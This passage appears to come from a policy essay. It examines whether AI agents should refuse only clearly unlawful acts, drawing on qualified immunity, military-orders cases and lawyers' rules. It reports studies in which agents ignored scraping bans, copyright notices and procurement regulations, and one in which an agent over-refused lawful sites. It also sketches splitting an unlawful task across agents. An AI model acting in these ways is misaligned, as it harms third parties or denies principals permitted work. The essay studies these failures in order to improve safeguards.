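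Part of this improvement probably came from making the rules less demanding. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version only forbids replies that "promote or condone" them. A reply containing a cake recipe clearly does not promote torture, but it is hard to say whether it discourages torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, though a lawyer would distinguish a duty to oppose something from a duty not to support it. The drop in entropy was also measured on a single model prompted in twelve ways, so different models might still disagree about the new wording.

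Rewriting could help legislators test a draft before enacting it, but it is less useful to an agent, which has to follow existing statutes.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently models apply the same text. Six models used written principles to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. When two models both treated a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A single model agreed with itself only 80.5 per cent of the time, so most of the disagreement did not come from differences between the models. The principles were not laws, but an agent this inconsistent about law might refuse a request one day and carry out the same request the next.

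### Comparing the scores with people and real disputes

Disagreement among models is useful to an agent only if it predicts disagreement among people. Dong and colleagues tested this by applying 20 university policies on free speech to 20 real campus controversies. The policies ranged from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a precise rule modelled on the legal test for incitement. Thirty people, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rated each policy. A language model also rated the policies while playing the roles of people with a stake in the issue, such as a student activist or a university administrator.

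The human and simulated rankings had a moderate correlation of 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The simulated ranking therefore accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation in the human one. This result comes from 20 policies on one subject, and Dong and colleagues did not compare the simulated raters with people in their other datasets. Scores are comparable only within one set of cases and raters, so a developer could not use 0.36 as a fixed cut-off for clarity.

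Directly asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity worked much worse, and the ratings were only weakly related to human disagreement. Dong and colleagues also built a set of policies to make this method fail, including some that sounded decisive but divided the simulated raters. The direct ratings put these policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. This matters for the clear-violation standard because the easiest way to build an agent that follows it is to have the agent ask itself whether an act is clearly unlawful.

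Language models may do better when asked more specific questions. Hall and Paschal (2026), in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, studied prediction markets, where people bet on future events and written rules determine who wins. They had a language model grade 10,000 sets of rules from Kalshi and Polymarket for ten possible flaws, then used past disputes to train a statistical model to predict disputes from these grades. Given one set of rules that led to a dispute and one that did not, the statistical model could pick out the disputed set about three times in four.

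The most telling flaws were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and the lack of a named source for settling the bet. These resemble problems that lawyers look for in contracts. Hall and Paschal give the example of an 1863 sale of cotton "ex Peerless from Bombay". No reader could have found the ambiguity in the words alone, because it arose from two ships called *Peerless* sailing from Bombay that season.

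The language model's training data may have included some of the disputes, which would make the result look better than it is. Hall and Paschal plan to test the method on contracts that are still open. They also point out that some events may be hard both to write rules for and to judge, so bad drafting may not have caused the disputes.

An agent that is right 75% of the time about which of two rules is more likely to cause a dispute could use that judgment as a useful warning to consult a lawyer. The judgment is much too unreliable to settle whether a particular act is a clear violation.

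### Single answers to open questions

In the insurance case *Snell*, a court had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which replied that it could. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) notes that other prompts produced the opposite answer, also with a tidy explanation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. A model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the deliberation and argument that people would normally go through. "Landscaping", for example, might mean making land look attractive, looking after plants or altering the ground. A judge who chooses one meaning has to defend the choice in public, and a higher court can reject it, whereas a model's answer may read like a plain fact about English.

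People also often settle ambiguous questions, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. But the clear-violation standard relies on the agent noticing that a question is open. If the agent wrongly settles on "unlawful", it may refuse an act it was free to do. If it settles on "lawful", it goes ahead, as the standard allows, but sees no reason to warn its principal or look for a safer method.

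An agent could protect itself against this by reporting how sure it is, provided that its estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match how often acts turn out to be unlawful. Suppose an agent refuses acts it rates as at least 90 per cent likely to be unlawful. If only 70 per cent of the acts it rates at 90 per cent really are unlawful, then three hundred of every thousand such acts it refuses will be lawful, instead of one hundred. None of the studies described here tests whether language models' stated confidence about legal questions is calibrated. Hall and Paschal come closest, since the contracts they rated as riskier ended in disputes more often, but those ratings came from a statistical model trained on past disputes, not from a language model's report of its own confidence.

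#### When models agree

Gur-Arieh et al. also question the aim of removing disagreement. He et al. treated disagreement about "humanity's benefit" as a defect to reduce, but Gur-Arieh et al. see it as a sign that reasonable people differ. They would be more worried if every model had given the same answer, because users might then think no other answer was possible.

Models may agree because the law is clear or because they learned from similar text. A few companies make most of the leading models, and many products run on the same ones. Developers tend to train models to sound confident and helpful. Polling several models therefore provides less independent evidence than polling the same number of lawyers from different firms.

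If five models each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a lawful act to be unlawful, and their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong about the same act about three times in 10,000. If they have all learned the same mistake, they will be wrong together one time in five. An agent cannot tell from five matching verdicts whether the models' mistakes are independent or shared. The panel used by He and colleagues was vulnerable to shared mistakes, because two of its five models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two were versions of Google's Gemma.

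Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer an argument but do not measure how often models share mistakes. Clifford and colleagues' figure of 73 per cent suggests that models are far from uniform, at least when the principles are vague. Developers could study the problem directly by comparing models' unanimous verdicts with court decisions issued after the models' training ended.

Sensitivity to wording can at least serve as a warning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system in which a model checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the post as borderline and sends it to a person. An agent could do the same with a statute. This would probably have flagged the trampoline case, though it would miss any mistake that the model makes under every paraphrase.

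### What agents do when a rule is explicit

Recognising a clear rule helps only if the agent follows it. Three sets of experiments published in 2026 tested agents on rules meant to leave little room for interpretation.

#### Scraping websites

*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) told six agents to scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. An agent complied if it did not scrape the content of a site that prohibited scraping.

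The table shows the percentage of prohibited sites on which each agent complied. The human figures come from an experiment in which people decided, site by site, whether to press a "scrape" button.

| | Plain request | Links to both policies | Full text of both, with a strong legal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 41.5 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0 | 16.6 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0 | 14.2 | 60.6 |
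| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0 | 4.7 | 62.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 11 | 7.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0 | 7.6 | 13.8 |
| People | 48.9 | 57.3 | 65.1 |

Imperial and colleagues describe human compliance in their abstract as comparable to that of the agents, but with a plain request people complied far more often than the agents did. People may have been more careful because they had to decide about each site separately. They were also poor at distinguishing sites that prohibited scraping from sites that did not, since they declined to scrape 38.9 per cent of the sites without a prohibition.

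Some agents were much better at telling prohibited sites from others when the request included the text of the policies. Given that text but no warning, Gemini declined to scrape 75.2 per cent of the prohibited sites and 1.5 per cent of the others, while Claude declined 83.6 and 8.2 per cent. These agents could therefore usually recognise a written prohibition, but they almost never acted on one when given a plain request.

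Opening the policies did not ensure compliance either. When GPT-5.2 had only the links, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8 per cent of the time, but it complied on 14.2 per cent of the prohibited sites. Imperial and colleagues examined a sample of violations from all six agents. The most common stated reason, at 69.7 per cent, was that robots.txt allowed scraping, with the agent disregarding the terms of service. Misreading the terms accounted for another 18.5 per cent. On 1,024 of the 1,626 prohibited sites, the prohibition appeared only in the terms, so an agent that relied on robots.txt would miss the prohibition on most of these sites.

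When the request told the agents to ignore the policies, Claude declined to scrape 99.7 per cent of the prohibited sites, but also 98.5 per cent of the permitted ones. It seems to have reacted to the suspicious request without checking whether scraping was prohibited.

#### Choosing images

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had agents choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain, and half came from a commercial library and carried a copyright notice in their file metadata. The researchers matched the two halves for subject and quality, so an agent could always do the job without using a restricted picture.

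Without a reminder to respect intellectual property, the eleven models chose restricted pictures in about 38 to 50 per cent of runs. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the weakest models did no better than chance. A reminder reduced the rate to between 10 and 25 per cent. People chose restricted pictures about 36 per cent of the time without a reminder and between 0 and 7 per cent with one.

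Hui and colleagues read the records of 100 violations. In about 45 of them, the agent never opened the metadata. In roughly another 25, it saw the copyright notice but lost track of it or assumed that the user already had permission. In only about 10, the agent recognised the legal risk and put the user's wishes first. Most of these violations were therefore failures to investigate or remember, and a better definition of "clear" would not prevent them.

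#### Buying from certified suppliers

The wording of a rule can also change whether an agent follows it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. For purchases of more than $1,000, a state regulation called for suppliers certified in environmental management. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for printer toner, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

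Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 per cent for the worst model to 89.5 per cent for the best. These totals are hard to interpret because they include trials in which the instructions said the rule was not mandatory. Choosing the cheaper supplier was lawful in those trials, but the study still counted it as non-compliance. The results for particular wordings are more informative. The table gives the percentage of compliant choices for five of the models. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little.

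| Model | Regulation "requires" certified suppliers | Same wording, with a small fine that is unlikely to apply | Neutral statement that the state has enacted a regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

A command is clearer than a neutral announcement, so an agent that refused only clear violations might well comply less often with the announcement. But a fine does not make a rule less clear, and Gemini stopped following an explicit requirement in most trials once it learned that breaking it would probably cost little. O'Keefe and colleagues' AI henchman would do the same, and neither version of the clear-violation standard would excuse this behavior.

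Pressure from users reduced compliance even more. When the wording was neutral, the fine was small, and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time. Across the whole study, agents that chose an uncertified supplier had nearly always noticed the regulation, which they mentioned in 96 per cent of these cases.

### Clear text and clear legal force

A website's terms can clearly prohibit scraping, yet a court might not enforce them. Imperial and colleagues acknowledge that enforceability depends on the jurisdiction, the purpose of the scraping and several areas of law, and they do not claim that any of the agents necessarily broke the law. Someone who ignores the terms might be breaching a contract, committing a crime or doing nothing unlawful.

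An agent that understands the words "no automated access" therefore still has to work out their legal effect. If that effect is doubtful, the clear-violation standard may allow the agent to scrape the site. But the agents in the experiment treated the terms as not legally binding in only 0.9 per cent of their stated reasons, so their low compliance is not evidence that they were applying the standard. A developer would also have to decide whether a breach of contract counts as "unlawful", since companies sometimes break a contract openly and pay compensation.

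With the pictures, the uncertainty can be about facts. Using a photograph from a commercial library infringes copyright unless the company has a licence. Hui and colleagues' agents had no information that the company held one, but a human designer who finds a photograph in an employer's project folder might reasonably assume that someone has paid for it. Asking the employer would settle the question faster than legal research.

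The scraping and copyright experiments left out most of the cases that would test whether an agent can recognise unclear law. Imperial and colleagues removed websites with conditional restrictions, and Hui and colleagues excluded situations in which the user could plausibly claim fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without permission. These exclusions made the results easier to score. A test of the clear-violation standard would include such cases and ask many lawyers about each one. An agent would do well if it refused what nearly all the lawyers considered illegal, and went ahead or asked for advice when the lawyers disagreed.

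## From an official's defence to an agent's duty

An agent that could perfectly distinguish clear violations from doubtful acts would still need a reason to treat the doubtful acts as permitted. Qualified immunity does not provide one, because it determines whether an official must pay damages after acting. The clear-violation standard applies earlier, when the agent is determining whether to act at all.

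### What an immune official still owes

An official who gets immunity because the law was unclear may well have broken the law. A court can still order the official to stop, the employer can impose discipline or dismissal, and prosecutors can bring charges if the violation was wilful. Suppose a police chief asks the city's lawyer about a new kind of search that no court has ruled on. A competent lawyer would warn that the search may be illegal and that a court may forbid it. She would not tell the police to go ahead just because nobody will have to pay damages. But an agent built on the clear-violation standard would reason much like that, concluding that it need not refuse to help because the search is not clearly illegal.

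In 1984 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished rules for how the public should behave from rules for how judges should treat people who have misbehaved. One of his examples is duress. The law forbids everyone to steal, but it instructs judges to excuse someone who stole under a threat of death. People who counted on the excuse might give in to threats too easily, so it helps that most people think only about the prohibition. Qualified immunity likewise does little harm to officials' behaviour as long as they think about what the law forbids. A developer who writes the immunity test into an agent makes a rule meant for judges into the agent's rule of conduct.

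Officials also have personal reasons, which agents lack, to avoid coming close to a clear violation. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who wants to make an example of a disrespectful prisoner. The warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. This violates clearly established law, so the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might get nothing. The agent is not a "person" who can be sued under § 1983, the medical staff acted on a forged note, and some states are immune from such suits.

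The clear-violation standard would stop the forgery, but it would not stop the AI warden from cutting the dose by a third to save money if doctors disagreed about the risk and no precedent had similar facts. A human warden might escape damages for this but would still have superiors, a reputation and a conscience to think about, while the agent is restrained only by its design.

O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that damages suits are a weak check on government, so the law relies heavily on precautions that apply before the government acts, such as injunctions, oaths, careful hiring and supervision. They see law-following AI as another of these precautions.

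### Fair notice for a machine

Armacost (1998), in *Qualified Immunity*, asks why ignorance of the law should excuse officials when it excuses almost nobody else. A careless driver cannot defeat a negligence claim by saying she did not know that carelessness was illegal. Armacost answers that notice serves as a proxy for fault. Most crimes are plainly wrong, so a court need not ask whether a murderer knew the statute. Notice matters when people are blameworthy only if they knowingly disobey the law, as with some tax offences. In immunity cases, courts ask whether the law was clear because a conscientious official would have known and obeyed a clear law. Armacost thinks that naming an official as a wrongdoer has moral value even if the employer pays the damages.

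None of this applies to an agent that refuses an order. The refusal comes before anyone has done wrong, and the agent loses no money or reputation by refusing. An agent can also search every reported case, whereas many police officers never hear about the rulings that bind them. If fairness to the one who acts were the only reason for requiring clear law, there would be almost no reason to apply that requirement to agents.

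On Armacost's account, a lack of precedent excuses officials only if their conduct was neither clearly prohibited nor wrong on its face. The judge in *United States v. Lanier* had sexually assaulted women in his chambers, and he did not need an earlier ruling to know that this was wrong. An agent could likewise refuse acts that are wrong by any ordinary standard, even if they are legally new. This would bring moral judgment back into the proposal, which was meant to rely on law partly because elected legislatures give law a legitimacy that a developer's moral views lack. But few people would be likely to object in a case like Lanier's.

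The other main reason for immunity is that officials who fear lawsuits may do too little. An officer who acts risks being sued, while the public gets most of the benefit of good police work, so inaction looks safer. Developers, by contrast, are paid for finished work and can lose customers if an agent refuses too often, though lawsuits and bad publicity push them towards caution. Which pressure is stronger probably varies between products. In the scraping experiments, most agents ignored nearly every prohibition when given a plain request, which does not suggest excessive caution.

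Defenders of the standard can reply that the people who build and use agents need notice, even if agents do not. A company that lets an agent run its payroll needs to know that the agent will not stop halfway because it doubts its reading of overtime law. A developer wants to tell customers in advance which jobs the agent will do.

This is a good argument for publishing the rule and having agents raise their doubts before they start, but a weaker one for proceeding in silence. Ordinary employers have no qualified immunity, so if the payroll turns out to break overtime law, the company may owe back pay even if the law was unclear. An agent that warned the company would give it better notice than one that predictably went ahead.

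### When nobody has done it before

New conduct has no precedent. This is a limited problem with the police, because most arrests resemble earlier ones. Agents are new, so for some years many of their actions will lack a close precedent.

In November 2025, for example, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law at issue in *Van Buren*. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise the assistant's visits, and Perplexity declined to label them in a way that would have let Amazon block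 them.

The trial court granted an injunction in March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if customers had let the assistant into their own accounts. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court as saying there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do. The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one accessing Amazon. It added that lenity supported this reading, because Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid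 To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected another request from Amazon in September.

Before the injunction, an assistant following the settled-law version of the standard could have kept shopping. The nearest precedent held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook, but Power Ventures had dealt with Facebook's servers directly. The appeals court's eventual ruling was also permissive. If it had agreed with the trial judge, the assistant would have made many illegal purchases while the law was unclear.

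The ruling covers only "access" under the federal Act and a similar Californian one, on these facts. Ropes & Gray think an agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers might get a different result. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. The scraping company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling against LinkedIn under the federal Act, but then lost on breach of contract and agreed to a judgment with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Eric Goldman, who added comments to McCarthy's post, thinks a provider that does too much for its users may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become responsible itself.

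Taken literally, "a tool, not a person" would mean that the clear-violation standard never required an agent to refuse. Most statutes forbid people to do things, so an agent asking whether *it* was about to break the law could always answer no. O'Keefe and colleagues would solve this by having the law impose duties on agents directly. A simpler method is for the agent to ask whether the act would be clearly unlawful if its user did it by hand. The many precedents about fraud, theft and extortion would then apply, however new the technique. But the method fails for rules about automation. Amazon, for example, objected to software browsing its shop for customers, though it doesn't object to them browsing by hand.

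### Rights that depend on vague standards

Courts apply the same immunity test to every right, but *Qualified Immunity Laid Bare* (Hessick and Richardson, 2021) shows that the test makes some rights much harder to enforce than others. If a rule plainly forbids police to question an indicted defendant about the charge without a lawyer, an officer who does so gets no immunity. But the ban on "unreasonable" searches and seizures depends on all the circumstances, so officers can usually disagree about what it forbids. In *Brosseau v. Haugen* (2004), the Supreme Court granted immunity to an officer who had shot at a burglary suspect as he drove away. The Court noted that reasonableness has no precise definition and that no earlier case about shooting at a fleeing driver "squarely" governed the officer's.

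A vague standard can allow for circumstances that a precise rule would miss, such as a driver speeding to get an injured person to hospital. Hessick and Richardson object that immunity turns this flexibility into a disadvantage for the people vague standards protect, though their rights are no less important. When courts lay down firm rules within a vague standard, those rules tend to favour the government, so the clear parts of such an area of law may be mostly permissions.

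An agent managing a warehouse's staff would have the same bias. It would refuse to pay anyone less than the minimum wage, because the law sets an exact figure. American law also requires many employers to make "reasonable" accommodations for disabled workers. If a packer with a spinal condition asked for a stool, the agent could turn her down as long as lawyers might disagree about whether her request was reasonable, even if the stool mattered more to her than a few cents an hour in pay.

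Reasonableness standards appear throughout the law, and agents may be fairly good at applying them. The workshop report describes a study in which language models judged carelessness much as human jurors do. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. The clear-violation standard would excuse agents from using that ability except in flagrant cases.

Hessick and Richardson also object that immunity shifts the loss from the official to the victim when the law is in doubt. Without immunity, an official must either find out what the law requires or risk paying damages, and will do the research if it is cheaper. With immunity, the loss falls on the victim, who cannot avoid the harm by reading up on the law. The objection applies even more strongly to AI agents, because legal research takes them so little effort, yet they have no reason to do it if they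 may proceed whenever they are in doubt.

Hessick and Richardson would make immunity harder to get when the right is more important. The Supreme Court has refused to do this, so an officer who wrongly kills someone faces the same test as one who wrongly walks onto a lawn. Other defences vary more with the seriousness of the harm. Duress, for example, traditionally does not excuse killing. Hessick and Richardson would also give less protection to officials who have time to think, and an AI agent can nearly always pause to think.

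### One reading, many copies

Ten thousand officials will interpret an unclear rule in different ways, and some will decline to act. Copies of one agent sometimes disagree too, but they share their training and, under the clear-violation standard, a policy of treating doubt about the law as permission to act.

Suppose 10,000 landlords each want to charge a tenant a new $200 fee of doubtful legality. If each landlord asks a local lawyer, and half the lawyers advise against the fee, 5,000 tenants pay a total of $1 million. If the landlords all use the same agent, it may charge all 10,000 tenants, for a total of $2 million, before any court has looked at the fee. Workshop participants pointed out that a developer also has to choose how an agent interprets law, for example by a statute's words or by its purpose, and be comfortable with the "automatic, large-scale execution of such choices".

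One advantage of uniformity is that the developer can correct every copy on the same day once a court rules against the fee, though the tenants would still have to get their money back.

The consequences could be much worse in government. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that a would-be dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse. Agents that refuse clear violations would provide some of the same protection, but not if the order is legally arguable. For example, a president might postpone an election under an emergency statute that no court has interpreted, with a supporting memo from government lawyers. Human officials would probably split, and those who balked would slow the plan down. If the agents all classed the question as unclear, none would have a duty to refuse.

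### Manifestly unlawful orders

Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. On 29 October 1956, the Israeli army brought forward the curfew in several Arab villages in Israel to five in the afternoon. Many villagers were away at work and did not know. Border police had orders to shoot anyone out after curfew, and at Kafr Qasim they killed nearly fifty people coming home, including women and children. Officers in some neighbouring villages had the same orders but let the workers through.

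A military court convicted eight men in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy rejected obedience as a defence because a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying above it "like a black flag". He meant a breach so flagrant that anyone with eyes and a heart would recognise it, not one that was hidden or that only legal experts would notice. A soldier who obeyed a less obviously unlawful order still had a defence.

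American courts used a similar test for Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley said he had been following his captain's orders. The judge told the court martial that this was no defence if Calley knew the orders were unlawful, or if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The court martial convicted him of murdering at least twenty-two people. On appeal in 1973, his lawyers argued for a test based on a person of the "commonest understanding", to protect the least capable soldiers. The majority thought the choice of test made no difference when the order was to kill infants and unarmed captives. One judge dissented because he thought the court martial should have applied the more forgiving test.

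Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person accused of a war crime can use the defence of superior orders only if they had a legal obligation to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful under the article.

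These rules are closer to the clear-violation standard than immunity is, because they specify which orders a subordinate must disobey. But the reasons for their high threshold mostly do not apply to software. A soldier may go to prison for disobeying a lawful order or for obeying an unlawful one, and he may have only seconds to decide and no lawyer to ask. Halevy's exclusion of illegality that only experts can see is fair to a conscript but makes little sense for an agent with an expert's knowledge of the law.

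The test in *Calley* and Article 33 is better in one respect, because someone who knew an order was unlawful loses the defence even if the illegality would not be obvious to others. A developer could copy this by making an agent refuse when most competent lawyers would call an act unlawful, or when the agent is confident that it is. The agent in the earlier pesticide example, which had worked out that a sale was illegal although lawyers disagreed, would then have to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about agents acting on eccentric readings of the law, but an agent that wrongly refuses to sell pesticide because of such a reading usually does less damage than one that takes drastic action.

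Article 33's treatment of genocide is also worth copying. A short list of acts that always count as clear violations would stop an agent from concluding that the gravest acts are unclear cases.

### Officials who followed orders

American civil rights law has its own version of the soldier's defence. *Qualified Immunity for “Just Following Orders”*, a 2026 essay in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, examines cases in which officials relied on a superior, a statute or policy, a lawyer's advice or a court order. Ten of the twelve regional federal appeals courts have refused to treat a superior's orders as a blanket defence. Most of them grant immunity only if "plausible instructions" could have led a reasonable officer to think the act was legally justified.

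An officer's immunity can depend on what the officer knew. In *Bilida v. McCleod*, two officers seized a pet raccoon from a house on a superior's orders. They got immunity because they knew that police and an animal control officer had been there recently and that raccoons can carry rabies, and nothing suggested that the order was improper. In *Halley v. Huckaby*, an officer who drove a child to a safe house without knowing the details of the case got immunity, but another officer who knew the facts did not.

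*Halley* is sensible for people, but a principal could easily abuse it with agents by splitting an unlawful job among twenty of them so that each saw only a harmless part. One would look up an address, another would hire a van, and none would know enough to refuse. Developers would have to make agents ask about the purpose of a suspicious task, or have one agent review the whole plan.

Most courts treat a lawyer's approval as only one factor among several in an official's defence. The First Circuit wrote that a "wave of the prosecutor's wand" cannot make an unreasonable arrest reasonable, although it wanted to encourage officers to seek advice. The Tenth Circuit considers how specific the advice was, whether the lawyer had all the facts, how competent the lawyer was and how soon the official acted on the advice. In *Sornberger v. City of Knoxville*, consulting a prosecutor did not help the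 police because they had given him a one-sided account. An agent whose user types "legal has approved this" could ask who approved it, when, and on what facts.

In one older case, a police chief told the mayor that firing an officer without a hearing would be unlawful, then fired the officer when the mayor insisted. The Seventh Circuit granted the chief immunity, partly because he had objected first and the order was within the normal range of personnel decisions. That seems a reasonable way to treat an employee who could lose his job. An agent has no job to lose, so if it believes an order is unlawful, objecting before complying should not be enough.

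### Lawyers' duties

Lawyers resemble the agents that O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind more closely than soldiers do. Lawyers know the law, work for someone else and often have to act before a legal question is settled. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, set out their duties.

Under Rule 1.2(d), a lawyer must not help a client do something the lawyer "knows" is criminal or fraudulent. The lawyer may explain the consequences of any plan and may help the client make a good-faith effort to find out what the law means, including by bringing a test case. The rule is narrower than an agent's duty should be, because it leaves out most torts and regulatory breaches. A lawyer could also benefit from not looking, since the rule covers only what the lawyer "knows". The Association's ethics committee responded to this problem in 2020 by advising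 that a lawyer must inquire further when the known facts make it highly probable that a client wants help with a crime or fraud. Agents need such a rule at least as much, since their most common failure in the copyright experiments was never opening the file's metadata.

Rule 1.13 covers lawyers who work for organisations. If a lawyer knows that an employee is breaking the law in a way that will probably cause the organisation substantial injury, the lawyer must normally report it to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary. If the board does not deal with conduct that is "clearly a violation of law", the lawyer may tell outsiders, provided that serious injury to the organisation is reasonably certain. Only this last step requires the violation to be clear, so lawyers may still have to report less clear violations internally.

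Rule 5.2(b) protects a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty". When a question has only one reasonable answer, both lawyers must follow it. When it has more, the supervisor decides and takes responsibility. This is close to the clear-violation standard, with the important addition that a qualified person has considered the question and will answer for the result. A user who tells an agent to "just do it" has not considered the question or taken responsibility for the result.

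| Rule | When it requires refusal | What happens in a borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified immunity | Never directly; the underlying law still forbids every violation | The official may owe no damages, but a court can still order a stop |
| Kafr Qasim judgment | The order is flagrantly unlawful | A soldier who obeys has a defence |
| *Calley* and Article 33 | The soldier knows the order is unlawful, or it is manifestly so | A soldier who obeys may have a defence |
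| Rule 1.2(d) | The lawyer knows the conduct is criminal or fraudulent | The lawyer may advise and help to test the law |
| Rule 5.2(b) | The supervisor's answer is unreasonable | The junior lawyer may follow the supervisor, who is responsible |

The lawyers' rules are the best model for agents, since they combine a fairly narrow duty to refuse with other duties that apply even when the law is unclear. They work partly because a lawyer who breaks them can lose a licence. Developers would need a substitute for that penalty, such as testing agents on doubtful requests and publishing the results.

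### What an agent could owe in the unclear zone

An agent that doesn't have to refuse could still have a duty to address its doubts. It could ask its principal for missing facts, warn of the legal risk, consult a lawyer, choose reversible steps, and record what information it had and why it went ahead.

These duties protect different people. Asking and warning mainly help the principal, who may face a lawsuit. They do little for a third party if the principal wants the harmful act done, as the prison warden did. Reversible steps help third parties more, because a court or a supervisor may intervene before the damage is permanent. A record lets the victim show later what happened. If the principal may cause serious harm, the agent should take the question to someone else with authority, as Rule 1.13 requires of lawyers.

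Warnings also lose their value if there are too many. People who see one before every purchase will soon click through without reading, so an agent should warn only about doubts that could change what a sensible person would do.

Suppose a woman who owns a hardware shop in Oregon asks her agent to log into her account at a wholesaler every hour and buy 400 heaters when the price falls below $60. The usual price is $75, so she would save at least $6,000. The wholesaler's terms do not mention software, but last month it emailed customers that AI agents may not use their accounts. Her agent runs on its developer's servers and would contact the wholesaler directly, so the Perplexity ruling does not settle whether its access would be unauthorised. It is also unclear whether an email can change the contract.

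Suppose the agent puts the chance that the purchase would be unlawful at 40 per cent, and estimates that an unlawful purchase would do $9,000 of harm to the shop and the wholesaler together. If it obeys, the expected loss is 0.4 × $9,000, or $3,600. If it refuses, there is a 60 per cent chance that it gives up a lawful saving of $6,000, so the expected loss is also $3,600. The agent may proceed under both the clear-violation standard and the more-likely-than-not rule, even though obeying and refusing have the same expected loss.

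Finding out is worth far more than either. In the earlier notation, an answer that removed all doubt would be worth the smaller of *p* × *H* and (1 − *p*) × *R*, before subtracting its cost. That value is highest at the break-even probability, where acting and refusing are equally good, and here it is $3,600. If a lawyer could give a firm answer only half the time, her advice would still be worth about $1,800, far more than a $400 fee. If thousands of shops had the same question, the developer could pay for the advice once and share it with all of them.

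The agent might not need a lawyer. It could first tell the owner about the email and ask whether she has any other arrangement with the wholesaler. She could also ask the wholesaler for permission, which would settle the matter. Meanwhile, the agent could stay out of her account and watch for the wholesaler's price alerts in her inbox. When the price dropped, it could message her the quantity and total, and she could log in and place the order herself. It would keep a note of the email, her instructions and its reasons for this approach.

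She would probably save most of the $6,000 and spend a few minutes at her computer. If the wholesaler sent no alerts and the owner was too busy to check prices, the choice would be harder, and the agent should wait for permission or advice before logging in. The heaters will still be for sale next week, though perhaps at a higher price.
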